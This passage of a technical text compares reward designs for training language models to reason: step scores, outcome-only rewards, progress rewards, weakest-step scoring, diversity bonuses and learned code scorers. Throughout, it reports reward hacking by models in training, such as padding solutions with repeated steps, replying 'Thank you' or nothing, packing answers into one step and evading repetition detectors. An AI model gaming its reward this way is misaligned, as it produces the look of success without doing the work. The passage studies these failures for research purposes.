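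The plain sum made the model much worse than it had been before training. The figure is from the first pass through the data because later passes gave even worse results. With both remedies, adding step scores improved the result by 0.86 points over training on correct answers alone. This gain is small, and some of it may be luck because the table has only one result per reward. Similar comparisons on other models mostly favoured the combination. The strongest model, however, only went from 83.30% before this training to 83.38% after it.

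Penalising length doesn't reliably prevent padding. If each step carries a penalty of 0.5 and a padded step scores 0.9, padding still gains 0.4 per step. Gao and colleagues tested artificially padded solutions and found that both a fixed penalty per step and dividing by length could still favour repetition over the original solution. Rescaling the scores to a standard range seemed to work at first, but the share of problems solved fell from 29.66% after two passes through the data to 12.36% after five.

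### The case for rewarding only the outcome

The strongest evidence that a language model can learn to reason without process rewards came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained with two rule-based rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent, although neither reward measured length or self-correction.

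DeepSeek tried process rewards and gave three reasons for leaving them out:

- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
- A learned scorer leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the whole process.

The company accepted that scoring individual reasoning steps helps to rank finished answers or guide a search, but found that the benefit in large-scale training was too small to justify the extra computation. It also suspected that human ideas about good reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

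The published evidence for the third reason is indirect. When DeepSeek trained a model with a learned score for helpfulness, the score kept rising while results on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in its final stage. However, the helpfulness score was for whole answers, not the individual steps within them. Gao and colleagues' padded solutions are more direct evidence, but they came from much smaller models.

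Outcome rewards were enough for R1-Zero partly because it could already solve some questions when training began, unlike the coin-tossing agent at the 20-step lock, which almost never succeeded. If a model solves a question 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains at least one success 93% of the time. The argument for outcome-only rewards is therefore strongest where a program can check the answer and the model already succeeds occasionally, and weaker for problems the model almost never solves.

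### Paying for progress

Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argued that process rewards should measure how much a step changes the chance of success. They estimate this chance with a separate model, the *prover*, which tries to finish the answer from each point. Suppose the prover succeeds 50% of the time from the question alone, 50% after the model restates the question, and 80% after the model finds the key idea. The restatement then earns 0, as would any further restatements, even if correct, and the key idea earns 0.3.

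If the prover stays the same, its chance of success is a potential. When an answer is complete, this chance is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With exact estimates, the progress rewards in the example therefore add up to 0.5 for any right answer and −0.5 for any wrong one, regardless of the steps in between. The difference is 1, the same as under the task reward, so the progress rewards favour only correct answers.

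Progress rewards measure how much a step changes a prover's chance of success, so their usefulness depends on the choice of prover. A prover that can recover from any mistake succeeds equally often after good and bad steps, and one too weak to solve the problem fails equally often, so rewards based on either don't distinguish good steps from bad ones. Setlur and colleagues proved that a prover weaker than the model in training can still help it. In their experiments, training with progress rewards was five to six times as sample-efficient as training with an outcome reward model, and more than 6% more accurate. However, the rewards come from a trained estimate of the prover's success, so a model can still exploit errors in that estimate.

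### Judging an answer by its weakest step

PURE, a method by Cheng and colleagues, values an answer by its lowest step score instead of the sum of its step scores. An answer with five steps scored 0.9 and an answer with ten steps scored 0.9 are both worth 0.9, and an extra step can lower the value but never raise it. Researchers often use step scores the same way to choose among finished answers.

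The program implements this by multiplying each score by a weight proportional to e^(−score/0.1) and adding up the results as usual. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the lowest receives 99.8% of the weight, and the total is about 0.2. Steps after the weakest one get almost no credit or blame.

With the ordinary sum, training collapsed by step 25. Opening remarks about how to approach a problem scored well, while attempts to solve it risked low scores, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. By step 80 its average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. The weakest-step rule kept training stable for over 200 steps and needed only about 30% as many steps as training on verified answers to reach a given accuracy on MATH.

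| Training signal, 7-billion-parameter maths model | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5 | 37.5 |
| Verified answers only | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Step scores only | 48.3 | 45.4 |
| Step scores, plus verified answers for 10% of problems | 53.3 | 46.0 |

Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3 for step scores, but their five listed results average 48.3, so one of the published figures must be wrong. The combined signal's advantage also depends heavily on one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 and the two separate signals each scored 60. For the general-purpose model of the same size, the combined signal led more consistently.

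The weakest-step rule can also be exploited, because an answer that doesn't attempt the problem has no weak steps. If the weakest step of a real solution scores 0.7, a single harmless remark that scores 0.95 earns a higher reward. From about training step 270, the model trained only on step scores began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The same problem appeared in every run without verified answers. The benchmark results come from the best saved version of each model, so they do not reflect this decline.

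Changing the baseline created another loophole. When the program subtracted the other answers' average step score from the score of each step, answers with more steps lost more in total, so the model learned to put its whole answer into one very long step.

Verified answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems were enough to prevent the empty replies, but not every other failure. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step scores in a run that also used verified answers, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right result. The checking program accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. Marking such solutions as wrong helped little, because the model found forms of repetition that the detector missed. Outcome checks therefore also have gaps that a model can exploit, although usually fewer than step scores have.

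### Bonuses for diverse answers

In language model training, a counterpart to the novelty bonus is a reward for answers that differ from one another. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, called DIVER. The model writes eight answers to a question, and the program measures how much each differs from the other seven. One measure is based on shared phrases, and the other is the fraction of an answer's formulas that appear in none of the others.

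Hu and colleagues present the bonus as potential-based shaping that preserves the optimal policy. They use the diversity d of the text so far as the potential, so after T tokens the shaping rewards add up to γᵀd(answer) − d(question). They set the diversity of the question to zero, so the bonus is γᵀd(answer), the leftover term that Grześ warned about. The guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end of the answer, and this condition does not hold here. If it did, the bonus would be the same for every answer and would have no effect on training, since GRPO gives each answer a single total.

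Diversity is much easier to achieve than correctness on hard problems, so Hu and colleagues limit the diversity bonus. They cap the diversity score at 0.65, multiply it by 0.1, reduce this weight during training, and give the bonus only for correct answers.

The last safeguard is more important than the small weight suggests. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, seven have a bonus of 0.02 and one has 0.065. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the unusual answer gets an advantage of √7 ≈ 2.65. A single correct answer among seven wrong ones, with no bonuses, gets the same advantage. Without the safeguard, training on the hardest questions would therefore reinforce an unusual wrong answer as strongly as it reinforces a lone correct answer elsewhere, however small the weight.

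The ablation fits this explanation. When the program gave the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, answers became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty limited the length, but accuracy remained poor. Training was stable when only correct answers received the bonus.

Even then, the bonus can change which solution method is best. A method that always works but gets no bonus has an expected reward of 1, while an unusual one with the full bonus gets 1.065 whenever it works. The unusual method has the higher expected reward if it succeeds more than about 94% of the time. The possible drop in success rate is small, and it shrinks as the weight on the bonus falls.

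On six mathematics benchmarks, DIVER averaged 43.1, compared with 40.7 for a version of GRPO adjusted to encourage exploration and 41.8 for the best competing exploration method. On three benchmarks from other subjects, it averaged 58.8, compared with 55.2 for the adjusted GRPO. The adjusted GRPO's answers were more diverse than DIVER's by both measures, so diversity alone does not explain the improvement.

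### Learned scores for programs

Running a program on test cases can supply an outcome reward for code, but good tests are scarce, and a program that fails one test usually gets the same zero reward as one that fails them all. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaced the tests during training with a learned score for the whole program. The scorer learned from pairs of programs in which one had passed every test and the other had not.

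A scorer that learns only which program is better gives raw scores with no natural zero. A valid but poor program might score −3, and an invalid one might score higher. Zhu and colleagues therefore check that the answer contains a single block of code with correct syntax. If it does, the reward is ln(1 + e^z), where z is the raw score. Otherwise the reward is 0. Since ln(1 + e^z) is always positive, any valid program gets a higher reward than any invalid one. A raw score of −3, for example, becomes about 0.05.

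"Validity-preserving reward shaping" does not preserve the optimal policy. The learned score replaces the test result, so its mistakes become part of the objective. Given one correct and one incorrect program, the scorer scored the correct one higher 87.9% of the time.

The results were nevertheless better than with the tests themselves:

| Training reward | Average on four benchmarks, 8-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
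|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| Skywork, a general-purpose scorer | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCode, an earlier scorer for code | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the denser signal. For example, the scorer can rank eight failing programs when the tests give all of them zero. The scorer also removes the need for tests on new problems. Adding 20,000 synthetic problems without tests raised the smaller model's average to 39.60. Skywork's scorer collapsed on this larger set, and answers quickly grew longer.

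Most of the gain came from the scorer rather than the shaping. Adding the validity check and the new formula to Skywork's scorer raised its average on the smaller model from 29.33 to about 32.0, still well below the result of training with tests. The experiment added both at once, so their effects can't be separated. Partial credit did not help either, since counting programs that passed more than 70% of the tests as good in the scorer's training data lowered the average from 38.56 to 37.94.

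CodeScaler shows that learned scores can work at least as well as exact checks in training. Its scorer still depends on exact checks, because its labels came from 24,000 problems with carefully verified tests. A scorer trained on problems with automatically generated tests gave worse results.

### Turns, format and language

Agents that act over many turns can receive intermediate rewards at more points. Zhao and colleagues' milestone rewards, for example, favour early progress. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead bases the reward on the number of turns. The model may answer again after a mistake, and a correct answer on turn t earns γᵗ, with a separate penalty for repeating an answer.

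Discounting the reward by a factor γ each turn is meant to discourage blind guessing. On a question with four options, a model that tries them one by one always finds the right answer by the fourth turn, so a plain reward of 1 for success does not distinguish it from a model that knows the answer. With γ = 0.5, a model that knows the answer receives 0.5 on the first turn, while the guesser averages 0.23. But this discount also gives little reward for persistence on hard questions, since a success on the fifth turn receives only 0.03, compared with 0.59 if γ = 0.9.

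Format rewards are less prone to padding because the model can earn them only once per answer. R1-Zero received a format reward for marking where its reasoning began and ended, with the same weight as its accuracy reward. If each is worth 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns as much as a right answer in the wrong format. This does little harm because the model can use the right format without giving up accuracy.

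R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, the language became steadily less consistent without this reward and stayed consistent with it. With the reward, mathematics results were about the same and coding results fell slightly. *DeepSeek-R1* justifies the lower coding results by the gain in readability, which makes consistent language a requirement and not just a training aid. A potential-based term could not have enforced this requirement, just as it could not make a robot arm prefer smooth movement.
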